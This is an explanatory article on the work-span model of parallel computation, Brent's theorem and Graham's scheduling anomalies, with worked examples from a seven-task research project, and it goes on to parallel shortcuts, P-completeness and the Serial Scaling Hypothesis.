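# Work, span and Brent's theorem: how far parallel effort can shorten proofs, research and engineering

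## What are work and span, and why does the longest chain of dependencies limit speed?

The work-span model is a computer science method for working out how fast a job can go when many workers share it. It treats the job as a set of tasks, some of which need the results of others. Work is the total effort all the tasks require, and span is the length of the longest chain of tasks that have to happen one after another. The total work limits how fast a small team can finish, but adding workers can't shorten the job below its span.

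Computer scientists built the model for programs that run on many processors at once, and most of the literature still uses "worker" to mean a processor. The same arithmetic applies when the workers are people, laboratories or AI systems, and the tasks are lemmas in a proof or experiments in a research programme. These settings differ in how much anyone knows about the tasks, their durations and their order before the job begins. Most of this follows from the code when the job is a program, but researchers have to guess much of it.

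### The dependency graph

Suppose a small research project has seven tasks. Task A is to frame the question. B, C and D are experiments that can't begin until A ends. E is an analysis of the results of B and C together. F is a follow-up experiment whose design depends on the results of E, and G is the write-up, which needs the results of D and F.

The dependency graph of this project is a drawing with one point for each task and an arrow from each task to every task that needs its result. A has arrows to B, C and D, B and C each have an arrow to E, and so on down to G. The table contains the same information, plus a last column used below.

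| Task | Days | Needs | Earliest possible finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (framing) | 2 | nothing | day 2 |
| B (experiment) | 3 | A | day 5 |
| C (experiment) | 3 | A | day 5 |
| D (experiment) | 4 | A | day 6 |
| E (analysis) | 2 | B and C | day 7 |
| F (follow-up) | 5 | E | day 12 |
| G (write-up) | 1 | D and F | day 13 |

A dependency graph contains no loops, because if E needed F and F needed E, neither could start. A research team may repeat an experiment after seeing the analysis, but the repeat is a new task with its own point in the graph.

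Lecturers at the University of Washington (2022) remind their students that durations are attached to the graph's points, which represent tasks, and not to its arrows. Passing a result from one worker to another therefore takes no time in this model. If a handover does take time, such as half a day to clean the data from B before E can use it, it has to be added as a task.

### Work, span and the quantities that go with them

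The work of a job, written T1, is the total time of all its tasks. Here it is 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 5 + 1 = 20 days. The 1 in T1 stands for one worker, who would need this long to do the job alone.

The span, written T∞, is the time along the longest chain of dependent tasks, which is how long the job would take with unlimited workers. Three chains run from the start of the project to its end. A-D-G takes 7 days, while A-B-E-F-G and A-C-E-F-G each take 13, so the span is 13 days.

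A critical path is a chain whose total time equals the span. This project has two, because B and C take equally long. *Parallel Algorithms*, a chapter of the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* by Thomas Cormen and colleagues, defines the critical path as *a* longest path through the graph, which allows for ties. For simplicity, A-B-E-F-G can represent both.

Listing every chain works for seven tasks but is impractical for seven thousand. The last column of the table shows a faster method, which takes the tasks in any order that respects the arrows and adds each task's duration to the latest finish among the tasks it needs. For example, G needs D (day 6) and F (day 12), so it can start after day 12 and finish on day 13. The largest number in the column is the span. The effort grows in proportion to the number of tasks plus the number of arrows, so the calculation takes little computation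 even for an enormous graph, provided that the tasks and their dependencies are known.

When a job consists of two smaller jobs that run one after the other, their spans add. If they run side by side, only the longer span counts. The work adds up in both cases, which is why it's possible to add a lot of work to a project without delaying it.

Depth is the number of tasks on the longest chain, ignoring their durations (some authors count arrows instead). The chain A-B-E-F-G has a depth of five tasks, or four arrows. Much of the computing literature uses "depth" and "span" interchangeably, which is fine when every step is a machine operation of roughly equal length. In a research project, depth can change while span stays the same. If the team records F as five one-day steps in a row instead of one five-day task, the depth rises from five tasks to nine, but the project takes exactly as long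 as before.

Parallelism is work divided by span, here 20/13, or about 1.5. Princeton University's lecture notes *Scheduling Parallel Computations* describe this ratio as a rough estimate of how many processors a job can use efficiently. If work and span are equal, the parallelism is 1 and a second worker has nothing to do. N independent tasks of equal size have a parallelism of N.

With a parallelism of 1.5, three workers can't finish three times as fast as one, even though three experiments can run at once as soon as A ends. With unlimited workers, one task is in progress on days 1 and 2, three on days 3 to 5, two (D and E) on day 6, and one from day 7 until the end. Lecturers at the University of Texas at Austin distinguish the highest number of processors that a job can keep busy at any moment, which is three here, from the average over the whole run, which is 20/13 and sets the limit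 on speed.

Even people who know the theory can easily make this mistake. In his blog post *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?*, Leiserson, who co-wrote the textbook, shows a graph of 18 instructions and invites readers to guess its parallelism by eye, perhaps about 3 or about 5. The longest path has 9 instructions, so the parallelism is 18/9 = 2, though Leiserson admits that it looks like more to him too.

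### Two lower bounds on the finishing time

TP is the shortest time in which P workers can finish a job. The model gives two lower bounds on TP, both with very short proofs.

The first comes from counting worker-days. In one day, P workers can do at most P days' worth of work. In TP days they can do at most P × TP. Since they have to get through all of the work, P × TP must be at least T1, and dividing by P gives:

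TP ≥ T1/P

For the example, two workers need at least 20/2 = 10 days, and four workers need at least 5.

The second bound comes from the chain. B cannot start until A ends, E cannot start until B ends, and the same goes for F and G. These five tasks can never overlap, so their 13 days must pass one after another no matter who does them. Therefore, for any number of workers:

TP ≥ T∞

*Parallel Algorithms* proves the same inequality by starting with a team of unlimited size. That team could always imitate a team of P by leaving its extra members idle, so it can never be slower. Since the unlimited team needs time T∞, a team of P needs at least that long.

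The finishing time is at least the larger of the two bounds. With one worker, the project takes 20 days. With two, the first bound is 10 days but the second is 13, so the project still takes 13 days, and adding more workers doesn't shorten it. The two bounds are equal when P equals the parallelism, T1/T∞. With fewer workers than that, the project is limited by a shortage of labor, and with more, by the wait for earlier results.

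Speed-up is T1 divided by TP, or how many times faster P workers are than one. The first bound caps the speed-up at P, and the second caps it at the parallelism, so the project can never go more than about 1.5 times as fast as it would with one worker.

So far these are only floors, and a floor alone doesn't show that anyone can reach it. Here two workers can. The first does A, B, E, F and G without a break. The second waits two days, does C while the first does B, then does D, and is free from the end of day 9. They finish on day 13, and a third worker would have nothing to contribute. It does matter that the second worker picks C before D, since E is waiting for C and nothing urgent is waiting for D. (How much a careless choice can cost in general is what Brent's theorem settles, by putting a ceiling on the time to go with the two floors.)

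Once a team has reached the span, it can finish sooner within the same graph only by shortening tasks on the critical path. Cutting F from 5 days to 3 shortens the project to 11 days. Cutting D from 4 days to 2 saves two days of labour but doesn't change the finishing date. Cutting B from 3 days to 1 doesn't change it either, because E has to wait for both B and C, and C still takes 3 days. The team would have to speed up B and C together. Project managers have long used the same reasoning to decide which delays to worry about.

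If everyone on the project worked twice as fast, both the work and the span would halve, and 13 days would become 6.5. Doubling the number of workers would halve only T1/P, leaving the span unchanged.

### Adding 100 numbers in two ways

The research project's span was determined by the tasks and arrows given in the example. But the same job can often be done in several ways, which have different graphs. The standard illustration is adding up a list of numbers.

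Suppose there are 100 numbers to add and each addition takes one second. The obvious method keeps a running total, adding the second number to the first, then the third to the result, and so on. That takes 99 additions, and each needs the result of the one before, so the graph is a single chain. Work and span are both 99 seconds, which means the parallelism is 1 and a hundred helpers would finish no sooner than one.

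The other method adds the numbers in pairs. *Thinking in Parallel*, Vishkin's (2010) class notes on parallel algorithms, illustrates it with eight numbers. The first round produces four sums, the second two, and the third the answer. With 100 numbers, there are seven rounds. The first has 50 additions, all independent of each other, and the rest have 25, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1. Any unpaired number is carried into the next round. The graph now looks like a tree, as in a tournament draw.

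The work is still 99 additions, but the span has fallen from 99 seconds to 7, and the parallelism has risen from 1 to about 14. The busiest round has 50 additions, so a fifty-first helper would never have anything to do.

The gap widens as the list grows. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 steps with a running total and 20 rounds with the tree. Doubling the list adds one round to the tree but doubles the length of the running total's chain.

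The tree works because the terms of a sum can be grouped in any way without changing the result. The graph of the running total doesn't show this. Someone who looked only at that graph would correctly calculate a span of 99, but might wrongly conclude that adding 100 numbers takes at least 99 seconds. A span is a limit on one way of doing a job. Establishing a limit on the job itself is harder, because that limit must hold for every graph that gives the same result.

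### How this differs from Amdahl's law

The better-known limit on parallel speed is Amdahl's law, which goes back to Amdahl's argument in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). Suppose a fraction s of the work is serial, so only one worker at a time can do it, and the rest divides perfectly among P workers. Then the speed-up is 1/(s + (1 − s)/P), which approaches 1/s as P grows. If 5% of the work is serial, no number of workers gives more than a twentyfold speed-up. The law takes s as given, but Leiserson objects that few programs split so simply into a serial part and a parallel part. The research project doesn't either. Only tasks A and G leave everyone else with nothing to do, and they make up 3 of the 20 days of work. That suggests s = 15% and a maximum speed-up of 6.7, when the true maximum is about 1.5. Setting s = 65% gives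 the right maximum, since 13/20 is 65%, but the formula then gives 16.5 days for two workers, who can finish in 13, because it doesn't account for D running alongside E and F. Choosing 65% also requires working out the span first. Leiserson treats Amdahl's law as a special case of the span bound, which seems right, because the bound reduces to Amdahl's limit of 1/s when all one knows about the graph is that its span is at least s times the work.

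### Where the model came from

Early designers of parallel algorithms often wrote down what each of a fixed number of processors should do at every step. Vishkin points out that this style forces the designer to spell out details that a machine could work out automatically, and that it doesn't show how the algorithm would behave with more or fewer processors.

The alternative is to describe an algorithm as a series of rounds, each with as many operations as the dependencies allow, and to consider processors later. The total number of operations is the work, and the number of rounds is the span. People usually credit this approach to Shiloach and Vishkin's 1982 paper *An O(n² log n) parallel max-flow algorithm*, which is about finding the greatest possible flow through a network. According to Vishkin, they noticed that a scheduling principle Richard Brent had proposed in 1974 for evaluating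 arithmetic expressions could also support an informal description of a much more complicated algorithm.

The approach has since gained several names. *Work-Optimal Parallel Minimum Cuts for Non-Sparse Graphs* (2021) lists "work-depth", "work-span" and "work-time" as labels for the same model, and traces "work-span" to *Introduction to Algorithms*. Most programmers now learn the idea from that textbook and the university courses around it. Researchers still use it to analyze new algorithms. For instance, *Parallel and (Nearly) Work-Efficient Dynamic Programming* (2024) analyzes each algorithm by its work and span, and the running time on P processors follows from those two numbers by a bound of the kind that Brent's principle made possible.

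## What does Brent's theorem prove, and what does it assume?

Work and span give two floors on the time a team needs to finish a job. Brent's theorem adds a ceiling, on the condition that no worker is ever idle while a task is ready to start. A task is ready once every task it needs has finished, and a schedule that meets the condition is called a greedy schedule. With P workers, every greedy schedule finishes in at most

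T1/P + T∞

The condition requires very little of whoever runs the project, since a free worker can pick any ready task and nobody has to know which tasks lie on the critical path.

For the seven-task project, with 20 days of work and a span of 13 days, the upper bound for two workers is 10 + 13 = 23 days. This bound is useless because one worker could finish in 20 days. A slightly more careful proof lowers it to 16.5 days.

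### Three results under one name

In *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), Brent asked how quickly several processors could evaluate a formula. For his main theorem, he rearranged the formula to shorten its longest chain of dependent operations. People now remember a short lemma near the end of the paper instead. If unlimited processors can carry out q operations of equal length in t steps, then p processors can carry them out in t + (q − t)/p steps.

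His proof takes the schedule for unlimited processors one step at a time. If a step contains s operations, p processors need s/p steps for it, rounded up. Rounding up adds at most (p − 1)/p to each of the t steps, so the total is at most q/p + t(p − 1)/p, which equals Brent's formula.

The method works on the seven-task project if each task is cut into one-day pieces. With unlimited workers, days 3, 4 and 5 contain three pieces each (one each from B, C and D) and no other day has more than two. Two workers need two days for each of those three days, so the project takes 16 days instead of 13. This schedule isn't greedy, because the team finishes each level before it starts the next. On the fourth day, for example, one worker does the first piece of D while the other waits, even though the second piece of B is ready. Workers also have to interrupt tasks and return to them later.

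Eight years earlier, in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, Graham (1966) had studied a setting closer to a real project, where tasks differ in length and workers never interrupt them. In his method, list scheduling, each worker who becomes free takes the first ready task on a shared priority list. This always produces a greedy schedule. Graham proved that, for the same job with n workers, the worst list takes at most 2 − 1/n times as long as the best. He published a follow-up, *Bounds on Multiprocessing Timing Anomalies*, in 1969.

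The upper bound of T1/P + T∞ for every greedy schedule came later still. In *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing* (1999), Blumofe and Leiserson credit Brent and Graham with showing that some schedule meets this bound. They credit an earlier paper of their own and *Speedup versus efficiency in parallel systems* (Eager, Zahorjan and Lazowska, 1989) with extending the result to all greedy schedules.

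Lecturers often credit Brent with all of this. San José State University teaches the greedy bound under the heading "Brent's Theorem (1974)", though its notes call the result a variant of Brent's. Westrick's *Lecture 2 Notes* (2025) names Brent together with Arora, Blumofe and Plaxton. The loose naming does little harm, because *Thread Scheduling for Multiprogrammed Multiprocessors* (Arora, Blumofe and Plaxton, 1998) points out that its proof for greedy schedules also covers Brent's level-by-level schedules with trivial changes. "Brent's theorem" below means the greedy bound.

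### Proving the greedy bound

If every task lasts a whole number of days, we can split each task into one-day pieces that must be done in order, without changing the work or the span. Each day of any greedy schedule is then either full, with all P workers busy, or slack, with at least one worker idle.

On a full day the team completes P worker-days of work. The job contains only T1 worker-days, so there are at most T1/P full days.

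On a slack day somebody is idle, which in a greedy schedule can only happen if every ready piece is already in progress. At the start of that day, the first piece of every longest chain of unfinished pieces must be ready, because if it were waiting for another unfinished piece, adding that other piece to the front would make a longer chain. By the end of the day, every longest chain has therefore lost its first piece, and the remaining span has fallen by one day. The span was T∞ at the start of the project, so there can be at most T∞ slack days.

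Adding the two counts gives T1/P + T∞.

The tighter form comes from noticing that some work also gets done on slack days. At least one worker must be busy on each of them, since otherwise nothing would be ready and the job would be over. If there are I slack days, they use up at least I worker-days, which leaves at most T1 − I for the full days. The whole schedule then takes at most (T1 − I)/P + I days. This grows as I grows, and I can't exceed T∞, so every greedy schedule finishes in at most

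(T1 − T∞)/P + T∞

This is Brent's 1974 formula with the work in place of q and the span in place of t. For the seven-task project and two workers, it gives 7/2 + 13 = 16.5 days.

After task A, two workers have three experiments to choose from. The table compares the 13-day greedy schedule described earlier, in which they start B and C first, to another in which they start B and D first.

| | B and C first | B and D first |
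|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | A (days 1–2), B (3–5), E (6–7), F (8–12), G (13) | A (days 1–2), B (3–5), C (6–8), E (9–10), F (11–15), G (16) |
| Worker 2 | C (days 3–5), D (6–9) | D (days 3–6) |
| Full days | 7 | 4 |
| Slack days | 6 | 12 |
| Finish | day 13 | day 16 |

Choosing D before C makes the schedule three days longer. The second worker follows the greedy rule throughout but has nothing to do after day 6. The schedule is still half a day shorter than the upper bound.

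### How far a greedy schedule can be from the best one

The upper bound on a greedy schedule's time is the sum of the two lower bounds. No schedule can beat either lower bound, so any greedy schedule takes at most twice the best possible time. The tighter form lowers this factor to 2 − 1/P, the same factor that Graham found. With two workers the factor is 1.5, and the poor choice above takes 16/13, or about 1.23, times the best possible time.

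A greedy schedule can take as long as the tighter form of the bound allows. Suppose ten workers have 90 one-day tasks and one ten-day task, with no dependencies. If one worker starts the long task immediately, the other nine finish the short ones in the same ten days. If all ten start with the short tasks, those take nine days, and then one worker spends ten more days on the long task while the others are idle. The total is then 19 days, which equals the bound.

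Graham reports that starting with whichever ready task heads the longest remaining chain lowers the worst case only to 2 − 2/(n + 1), or about 1.82 instead of 1.9 for ten workers. The rule helps far more when the tasks don't depend on each other, lowering the factor to 4/3 − 1/(3n), or 1.3 for ten workers. Finding the best schedule is NP-complete, as Arora and colleagues note, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large graph. For a research programme this probably matters less than it sounds, since an estimate of the span can easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

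### Why extra workers stop helping

The lower bounds and the upper bound are easier to tell apart in a larger job. Suppose a programme has 10,000 days of work and a span of 100 days, so its parallelism is 100.

| Workers | Best conceivable time (days) | Greedy ceiling (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| 50 | 200 | 298 |
| 100 | 100 | 199 |
| 200 | 100 | 149.5 |
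| 1,000 | 100 | 109.9 |

With ten workers, the upper bound on completion time is only 9% above the lower bound, so almost any sensible way of sharing out the tasks will do. This is why Leiserson (2022), in *Scheduling Theory and Task-Parallel Algorithms I*, advises programmers to aim for about ten times as much parallelism as they have processors.

The lower bound on completion time stops falling at 100 workers, where P equals the parallelism. More workers can still reduce the upper bound, because a poor choice of task causes less delay when more workers are available. But going from 100 workers to 1,000 saves at most 99 days, and it saves nothing if the first 100 were already organized well enough to finish in the minimum time.

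On average, at most 10% of the thousand workers will be busy, because they can't finish before day 100, by which point they have been available for 100,000 worker-days and used only 10,000. Eager and colleagues studied this trade-off between speed-up and efficiency, and asked how poor both can be at once. Efficiency is the share of the workers' time that goes into useful work, T1/(P × time). The share of the largest possible speed-up that the team achieves is T∞/time. These add up to (T1/P + T∞)/time, which is at least 1 by the greedy bound. A greedy team that gets only 30% of the possible speed-up must therefore be at least 70% busy, and would benefit from more people.

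### What the theorem assumes

The proof doesn't use advance knowledge of the graph or of how long the tasks will take, but it assumes that the graph is the same whatever order the team chooses. Blumofe and Leiserson call a program deterministic when this holds, and they analyze each finished graph without considering how it arose. In research, the order often changes the graph. The result of one experiment can make three others pointless, so two teams that start in different places end up with different graphs. The theorem still bounds the time for whichever graph a team ends up with, but the guarantee of "at most twice the best" compares only schedules of that same graph. A team that had asked a better question first might have finished much sooner.

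The theorem also assumes that any free worker can do any ready task. Suppose the project's four experiments (B, C, D and F) all need the same machine. They can't begin until A ends on day 2, they take 15 days in total, and G takes another day after the last of them. The project then needs at least 18 days however many people work on it, longer than both the 13-day span and the 16.5-day ceiling. The same delay arises if only one member of the team knows how to run experiments. *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints* (Garey and Graham, 1975) extends list scheduling to tasks that compete for limited resources.

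The theorem also assumes that every task succeeds the first time. If F works only half the time and the team repeats it until it does, F takes 10 days on average instead of 5, and the average span rises from 13 days to 18. Failures cause more delay when many tasks run in parallel and the next step needs them all. With 20 parallel experiments that each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one needs repeating is 88%.

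Probably the least realistic assumption is that hand-overs between workers take no time. Brent states that he ignores the time needed to communicate between processors and to store and fetch data. The 1993 paper *LogP*, which presents a more realistic model, criticizes the most popular parallel model of the time for assuming that communication takes no time, and warns that algorithms that exploit this assumption can perform poorly on real machines.

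Hand-overs can increase the span. If each hand-over in the seven-task project takes one day and a different person does each task on the chain A-B-E-F-G, its four hand-overs lengthen it from 13 days to 17. In general, k hand-overs of h days each add k × h days to a chain. The number of tasks in a chain (its depth) therefore matters as well as their total duration. A chain of ten 10-day tasks and a chain of a hundred 1-day tasks both take 100 days when hand-overs take no time. If every task changes hands and each hand-over takes half a day, the first chain takes 104.5 days and the second takes 149.5.

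A team can avoid some of this by keeping connected tasks with one person. If the first worker does A, B and D, and the second does C, E, F and G, no chain has more than one hand-over and the project takes 14 days. It can't take 13, because running B and C at the same time requires someone to start one of them from a colleague's result. With hand-overs of h days, this plan takes 13 + h days. If h is more than three, it's quicker for one worker to do both B and C while the other does D, which takes 16 days. If hand-overs take a week or more, a second worker can't shorten the project.

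Adding up 100 numbers shows that the best way to divide a job depends on this cost. The tree from the previous section took 7 seconds, in seven rounds. If every sum takes 20 seconds to pass on, the six hand-overs between rounds raise that to 127 seconds, which is worse than the 99 seconds one person needs with a running total. But if ten people add ten numbers each (9 seconds), pass on their subtotals (20 seconds), and one of them adds those up (9 seconds), they finish in 38. Coarser tasks give up some parallelism in exchange for fewer delays. (For groups of AI agents, researchers have begun to measure what coordination costs.)

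### When more workers make a job slower

Brent's theorem gives an upper bound on the finishing time, and that bound falls as the team grows. Graham showed that the finishing time itself can still rise when the team grows, when tasks become shorter, or when some of the dependencies are removed.

Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* works through Graham's nine-task example. Task 1 takes 3 days, tasks 2, 3 and 4 take 2 days each, tasks 5 to 8 take 4 days each, and task 9 takes 9 days. Task 9 can't start until task 1 is finished, and tasks 5 to 8 can't start until task 4 is finished. The priority list ranks the tasks in numerical order.

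With three workers, tasks 1, 2 and 3 start at once, and task 4 runs from the end of day 2 to the end of day 4. When task 1 finishes on day 3, tasks 5 to 8 still can't start until task 4 is done, so the worker who did task 1 starts task 9 and finishes it on day 12. The other two workers do tasks 5 to 8 and also finish on day 12.

A fourth worker can start task 4 immediately, so tasks 5 to 8 become ready on day 2. They come before task 9 on the list, so by day 3 all four workers are busy with them. No worker is free to start task 9 until day 6, so it ends on day 15.

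| Change to the job | Finish |
|---|---|
| Three workers, original tasks | day 12 |
| Four workers | day 15 |
| Three workers, tasks 5 and 6 no longer need task 4 | day 16 |
| Three workers, every task one day shorter | day 13 |

Each anomaly occurs because the change lets short tasks start earlier, and they then occupy the workers just when the long task becomes ready. The anomalies don't contradict Brent's theorem, because the completion times still fall between the floor and the ceiling. The job has 34 days of work and a span of 12 days, so the ceiling is about 19.3 days for three workers and 17.5 for four.

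Graham also showed that if a team grows from n workers to n′, the new schedule takes at most 1 + (n − 1)/n′ times as long as the old one, even if the priority list changes too. Going from three workers to four can therefore add up to 50%, though it adds 25% in this example. For a larger team, there is always some list that does at least as well as before. Here, moving task 9 to the front of the list lets four workers finish on day 12 again. A manager who noticed the problem could easily make that change, so the anomaly is a bigger risk where a fixed rule assigns the tasks and nobody checks for a long one at the end of the list.

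### Scheduling tasks that appear during the run

A greedy schedule requires tracking at every moment which workers are free and which tasks are ready. In a large program this adds a lot of overhead, because running tasks constantly create new ones and a central list of them becomes a bottleneck. Many systems use work stealing instead. Each worker keeps its own pool of ready tasks, adds new ones as they come up, and takes the most recent when it needs work. A worker whose pool is empty picks another worker at random and takes the oldest task from that worker's pool. If that pool is also empty, it tries another worker.

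Work stealing isn't quite greedy, since a worker may try several empty pools while a task sits ready in another. Blumofe and Leiserson proved that, for programs in which each subtask reports back only to the task that created it, the expected time is still at most T1/P plus a constant multiple of T∞. This is an average over the random choices of whom to steal from, and the constant doesn't depend on the program or the number of workers. The workers need no information about tasks that don't exist yet.

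The argument resembles the proof of the greedy bound, with steal attempts in place of idle time. At every step each worker is either doing a task or trying to steal one. The tasks take T1 worker-steps in total, so the proof only needs to bound the number of steal attempts. The oldest task in a pool tends to have the longest chain still ahead of it, so stealing it tends to advance the critical path. Blumofe (1998), in a talk also called *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing*, shows that every P attempts have at least a one-in-four chance of cutting a measure of the remaining chains by a twelfth. The expected number of attempts is therefore at most a constant times P × T∞. Dividing by P workers gives the extra term.

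That constant is about 50 if you work through Blumofe's proof, which would be a weak guarantee for any job without enormous parallelism. But Blumofe gives T1/P + T∞ as a good approximation in practice, so the constant is close to 1 for real programs. In *Cilk*, which describes a programming system built on work stealing, Blumofe, Joerg and colleagues also found that work and critical path accurately predicted their programs' performance.

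Arora and colleagues extended the guarantee to programs with any pattern of dependencies and to machines where the number of available processors changes during the run. If a program is set up for P workers but gets only PA processors on average, its expected time is at most a constant times (T1/PA + T∞ × P/PA).

Work stealing also limits hand-overs, because a task changes hands only when a worker has run out of things to do. In Blumofe and Leiserson's analysis, expected communication grows with P × T∞, so extra work doesn't increase it unless the span also grows. A job with far more parallelism than workers can therefore run for a long time with few thefts. However, while a processor can pick up a stolen task by copying a small block of memory, a researcher who takes over a half-explored question may need days to learn what the previous person knew.

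## Can the longest chain be shortened by reorganising the work?

A team can sometimes shorten the longest chain by finding another procedure for the same job, as with the tree of sums. That tree needed no extra work, but a shorter chain usually requires more, and for some problems nobody has found a much shorter chain.

### Collapsing many steps into one

Suppose a saver wants to know her account balance after 1,024 months. Each month the bank multiplies the balance by an interest factor and then adds a deposit. She knows all the factors and deposits in advance. The obvious method is to calculate month by month, which takes 2,048 operations. Each operation needs the result of the one before, so a second worker would have nothing to do.

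In fact, a second worker can start on the later months without knowing the balance they begin with. Suppose two consecutive months have factors r and s and deposits d and e. An opening balance x then becomes

s(rx + d) + e = (sr)x + (sd + e)

The calculation for two months combined has the same form as for a single month: multiply by one number, then add another. Finding the two new numbers takes three operations but only two steps, because the two multiplications can run at the same time. Workers can merge the 1,024 months into 512 pairs, merge those into 256 groups of four, and so on. After ten rounds, two numbers describe the whole period, and applying them to the opening balance takes two more steps. The span falls from 2,048 steps to 22, while the work rises from 2,048 operations to 3,071.

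The main theorem of Brent's 1974 paper extends this to every formula built from additions, multiplications and divisions, however deeply nested. With enough processors, a formula containing n numbers can be rewritten in an equivalent form that takes at most about 4 log₂ n steps, where log₂ n is the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1. The savings account involves 2,049 numbers, so this limit comes to about 44 steps. Any method needs at least 12, because each operation combines only two values, so k steps can combine at most 2^k numbers.

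Brent chooses a part of the formula, x, so that the remaining pieces each contain about half the numbers or fewer. However complicated the rest is, the whole formula equals (Ax + B)/(Cx + D), where A, B, C and D don't depend on x. One group of processors can work out those four values while another works out x. Brent then does the same to each piece, and each halving of the size adds four steps.

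The rearranged formula takes up to 10(n − 1) operations instead of n − 1, so Brent's result guarantees a faster calculation than the ordinary method only with more than ten processors. Rearranging the formula also takes work. *Restructuring of Arithmetic Expressions for Parallel Evaluation*, a report on the same problem, states that this work grows faster than n log n, so for a long formula it exceeds the work of evaluating the original once. Rearranging is therefore worthwhile mainly when people use the same formula many times. Brent also warns that when a computer rounds its results, the rearranged form of a formula with divisions can be inaccurate.

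All of this works because a short summary can replace a long run of steps. If the bank squared the balance every month before adding the deposit, a summary of ten months would involve the 1,024th power of the opening balance. Summarizing a longer period would take far more effort than working through it month by month.

### Following a chain by doubling

Pointer jumping is a way to follow a long chain of links quickly. Suppose 1,000 people stand in line. Each person knows only who is directly in front and wants to know their own position. Counting from the front takes 999 steps.

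With pointer jumping, everyone acts at once. In the first round, each person asks the person in front, "Who is in front of you?" and learns who is two places ahead. In the second round, each person asks the person two places ahead who is two places ahead of them, and learns who is four places ahead. The distance doubles every round, so after ten rounds everyone knows who is at the front of the line and how far away that person is.

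The span falls from 999 steps to 10. But nearly everyone has to ask a question in nearly every round, so the work rises from 999 steps to about 9,000. A team of clerks doing the asking would need about ten members for the method to save any time.

Pointer jumping also requires every link to exist at the start. A search through the scientific literature can meet this condition, since each paper's references are already in print. A series of experiments doesn't meet it if researchers need the result of each experiment to design the next.

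### Problems that seem to stay serial

Computer scientists have tried to work out which problems have a fast parallel procedure. They classify problems by how solution time grows with the input size, n. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in at most about n^k steps, for some fixed k. The class NC contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve in at most about (log n)^j steps with at most about n^k processors, for some fixed j and k. NC stands for "Nick's Class", after the computer scientist Nick Pippenger.

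*Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) uses sorting to show why dividing up the usual method may not be enough. If workers each sort part of a list and then merge their parts in pairs, a single worker has to do the last merge and go through the whole list. A faster parallel method compares every pair of items at once. The workers then find each item's position by counting the items that belong before it, adding the results in pairs until one total remains. For 1,000 items, this takes one round of 499,500 comparisons and about ten rounds of addition, whereas one worker using a good ordinary method would need only about 10,000 comparisons.

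Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many by taking their tasks in turn. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC. The P-complete problems are the most likely exceptions. A problem in P is P-complete if fast parallel methods can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel solution to any P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P, and NC would equal P.

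The standard example is the Circuit Value Problem, which can be described with a long list of lamps. The first few are already on or off, and a rule sets each later lamp according to one or two lamps before it. For example, lamp 50 might be on only if lamps 12 and 49 are both on, and lamp 51 might be on only if lamp 50 is off. The problem is to find out whether the last lamp is on. One worker can do this by going down the list. If most lamps depend only on the first few, many workers can share the job, but nobody knows a way to share it that is fast for every set of rules. The problem is P-complete because computers consist of logic gates that behave like these lamps, so drawing out a computation gate by gate turns it into a question about lamps.

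Most experts believe that NC and P are different and that P-complete problems are therefore inherently sequential, but nobody has proved it yet. Greenlaw and colleagues wrote in 1995 that they knew of no problem in P that anyone had proved to be inherently sequential, and that is still the case.

General methods for shortening computations have done badly, which is part of the reason to believe that some computations can't be shortened much with a practical number of processors. One method cuts T steps to about √T by working out in advance what the machine would do over the next √T steps from every situation it could be in. This would reduce a million steps to about a thousand, but the number of processors needed grows exponentially with √T and would far exceed the number of atoms in the universe.

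One natural approach has also been proved to fail. If the lamp problem had a fast parallel solution, a single worker could solve it with very little memory. Greenlaw and colleagues explain that nearly all known methods store the states of some lamps, discard others and recompute them when needed. For some lists of n lamps, any such method must store about n/log n states at once, which is far too many. A proof that NC = P would therefore probably need a new kind of method.

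Even if P-complete problems are inherently serial, many workers can still solve them much faster than one. The lamp problem remains P-complete when the lamps are arranged in rows and each row depends only on the row before. But with 1,000 rows of 1,000 lamps, 1,000 workers can finish in 1,000 steps instead of a million. A method that takes (log₂ n)^4 steps counts as fast in the theory but needs about 158,000 steps when n is a million. The classes describe how time grows as problems get larger without limit, so they are a poor guide to how much a team could speed up one project of a given size.

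### A serial procedure for a parallel problem

Some P-completeness results are about the answer that a particular procedure would give, and another procedure may find an equally good answer much faster.

A common rule for packing items of different sizes into few boxes takes them from largest to smallest and puts each in the first box with room. Where an item goes can depend on where all the larger ones went, so the procedure has a long chain. Finding the exact packing that this rule produces is P-complete, but Greenlaw and colleagues report that an NC method produces a different packing with the same guarantee on the number of boxes.

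The same thing happens with systems of linear equations. Gaussian elimination repeatedly uses one equation to remove an unknown from the others, and it is P-complete with the usual rule for choosing the next equation. But the solution doesn't depend on those choices, and other methods find it in NC.

Accepting an approximate answer sometimes helps too. One example is finding the largest number d for which a network contains a group whose members each have at least d links within the group. NC methods can guarantee any fraction of the true maximum below one half, but an NC method that guaranteed half or more would prove that NC = P. For some other P-complete problems, even a very rough NC approximation would prove that NC = P.

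A long chain in a finished project's records is therefore weak evidence that the next team will face one, unless that team has to reproduce the same intermediate results.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to machine learning. They claim that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems change, progress requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. Their main concern is that popular neural networks, such as transformers, do only a fixed number of serial steps in each pass over their input.

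The paper combines theorems with an unproved assumption and a conjecture.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some problems in P are not in NC (which the paper calls TC) | Widely believed, unproved |
| Predicting certain cellular automata (rows of cells that update by simple rules) is inherently serial | Follows from earlier theorems if NC ≠ P |
| For some decision problems, no fast parallel method can always earn a fixed share of the best reward | New theorem, if NC ≠ P |
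| Diffusion models built on a network of fixed depth gain only a constant amount of serial computation from extra steps | New theorem for well-trained models whose range of possible outputs doesn't grow too complex |
| Cellular automata, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions are all inherently serial in general | Hypothesis |

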